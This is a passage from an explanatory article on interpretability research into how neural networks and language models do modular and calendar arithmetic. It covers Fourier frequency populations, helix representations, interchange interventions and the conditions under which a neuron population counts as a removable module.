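
cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*)

This is highest when *k* is the right answer, but it can be just as high or nearly as high elsewhere. On a 12-hour clock with populations for frequencies 1, 3 and 5, the contributions are:

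| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Frequency 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| **Total** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Frequency 1 barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, and frequency 3 can't separate it from answers four steps away. These weaknesses involve different wrong answers, so the sum of the two singles out the right answer. This is an ensemble of heuristics, but it has a short and exact description.

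McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies are enough. If the network picks *m* frequencies at random, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δ*m* with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

A lead of a tenth of the maximum (δ = 0.1) with 90% probability requires five frequencies for *n* = 59 and only nine for *n* = 5,000. The number of frequencies counted in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

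To test the description, they fitted waves to the neurons and replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. In MLPs with one to four hidden layers, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. Transformers needed an additional type of wave after the first layer. An arbitrary set of neurons with an invented variable would fail this test, because the replacement has to work in the network.

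Across 100,000 MLPs with *n* = 91, every frequency appeared about equally often. Two networks can therefore use the same procedure without sharing any populations. Earlier researchers saw different algorithms in some of these networks, while McCracken and colleagues see versions of one algorithm. A list of one network's populations doesn't apply to other networks the way a description of the procedure does.

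They don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why networks with a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings use only a few frequencies instead of about *n*/2. About a quarter of their runs also contained neurons that combine several frequencies, which don't fit neatly into one population. These networks only do addition, so their neurons never have to serve another task.

### Numbers as helices

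*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, finds similar waves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in the first two of these models. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the residual stream at the position of a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each *T* places the number on a circle, and *a* itself places it on a line, which combines with a circle to form a helix.

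Adding numbers then means adding angles. On the circle with *T* = 10, 36 is at six tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine tenths. These angles add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this helix into an answer.

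Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a prompt with a different first number and patching in a state for the original number. The table shows how much each method raised the logit of the original answer at the layer where that method worked best.

| Task | True state | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
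| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |

Principal components are the directions in which the states vary most, so they are a strong general-purpose summary of the same size. The helix works better than they do on addition and subtraction but not on division or multiplication, where the model seems to use some other structure as well.

The helix and the bag of heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A rule for even results corresponds to a position on the circle with *T* = 2, and a rule for results ending in 8 corresponds to a position on the circle with *T* = 10. Range rules correspond to the line and the largest circle. But the helix describes what the residual stream contains, and Feucht and colleagues object that this kind of work mostly doesn't show how the model implements or uses such shapes.

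### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers make matching changes to the network and the algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with their tiny networks, and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

Feucht and colleagues applied this to questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B. For each variable, they trained a search for a small set of directions in the residual stream, eight in the case of months. A swap changes the stream only along these directions:

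new state = *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_c − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ)

Here *h*ₒ is the state on the original prompt, *h*_c is the state on the other prompt, and the columns of *R* are the directions. If the directions hold the starting month, copying the state's components along them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, which is two months after October.

Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points for swaps of the starting month and reached 100% for swaps of the final answer. So this layer combines the two inputs into a result.

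The model might add directly on a circle of 12 months, or it might compute an ordinary sum, such as 6 + 8 = 14, and convert it to February later. To find out which, Feucht and colleagues swapped the state from month questions into prompts of the form "a + b =". The model answered with the ordinary sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both mean September.

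This largely answers the objection that any set could be a population, since "the month" was a sensible candidate for the variable and still failed the test. The test can also find a working population when the model's answer is wrong. When the model got month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swapping still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

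A high score doesn't rule out other algorithms that fit, as the tiny networks showed. The swaps also act on directions in the residual stream, so they don't identify which neurons are responsible. Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 neurons separately, by how closely the neurons' output vectors lined up with the directions for the sum.

These neurons divide into clusters that respond to the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster writes to its own plane in the residual stream. The output vectors in a cluster, weighted by their activations, add up to a vector whose angle gives the sum's position in that period, much as motor neurons together indicate a direction. The cluster for period 2 has one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Ablating just these two damaged one variable, as the definition requires, by shifting probability from the right answer to its neighbours,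 which have the wrong parity.

Feucht and colleagues could also change the answers to month questions by altering these periodic features, even though they had located them using only addition. But they had to make the features ten times as large as normal, so the features may not fully control what later layers do.

### A population that nobody can remove

A population can pass all of these tests and still be a poor target for removal. In the 12-hour clock, we can describe the population of neurons with frequency 3 exactly and name its variable. But ablating all of these neurons lowers the right answer's total from 3 to 2 and raises its strongest rival's to only 1, so the network still gets every sum right.

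Other populations are used for more than one task. When Kantamneni and Tegmark ablated the helix for a number, performance on addition fell about as much as when they ablated the whole state at that position. But subtraction uses the same helix, so removing it would damage subtraction too. The 28 neurons have a similar problem. The 16 that matter for months all belong to the addition population too, so ablating them to block month questions would also damage ordinary sums. Because the model really does reuse these neurons, a better place to intervene might be the later step that turns 14 into February, but Feucht and colleagues haven't analysed how that step works.

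Graded membership adds a trade-off. Suppose six heuristics have memberships of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0 in population A. In population B, the same six have memberships of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. If their effects simply add up, removing A has these results:

| Lowest membership in A that we remove | Share of A removed | Share of B lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 15% |
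| 0.15 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 65% |

No row separates A from B cleanly. The right cut-off depends on how much of A one is willing to leave behind and how much of B one is willing to lose, and the network's structure doesn't determine that.

The choice of cut-off also affects how a module is described. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons with an alignment above 0.4, and they suspect that this excluded some with long periods. When they kept only the 28 selected neurons in that layer, most of the new errors occurred on sums of two large numbers.

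Populations with no neurons in common can still have overlapping variables. The last digit of a number determines both whether it is even and its remainder after division by 5. Someone who starts from digits would therefore put the clusters for periods 2, 5 and 10 into one population, while someone who starts from periods would keep them apart. If we replaced only the period-2 cluster's activity on an odd sum with its activity on an even sum, the period-10 cluster would still support an odd last digit. No even number has an odd last digit, so the result would depend on which cluster has the stronger effect on the output.

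### What a population must show to count as a module

The word "population" does no work unless a set of heuristics can fail to be one. Five conditions would make it possible to fail:

- Researchers can state the variable without listing the members, and they state it before choosing them.
- Swapping the population's state between new prompts changes the answer as changing the variable would. Random sets of the same size and rival variables do clearly worse.
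- Ablating the population disrupts its variable and leaves unrelated ones intact.
- Some cut-off includes most of the population's effect and little of any other population's, and moving it slightly changes little.
- Repeated searches find populations that behave alike, even if their members differ.

The first two conditions are enough for an explanation. If a population meets them, we know what the network computes at some point and can predict what happens if that value changes. The third and fourth make the population a module that someone could remove. The fifth rules out populations that appear in only one run of a search. It requires different runs to agree on the population's behaviour, not its members, because the members may well be arbitrary.

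The period clusters in Llama-3.1-8B come closest to meeting these conditions. They have simple variables, and the two parity neurons show that damage can have specific effects. Swaps support the sum as a whole, but the clusters' variables depend on each other, so one can't expect to change them separately. The digit groups have clear variables but did less well on swaps, and description-length groups start without a variable.
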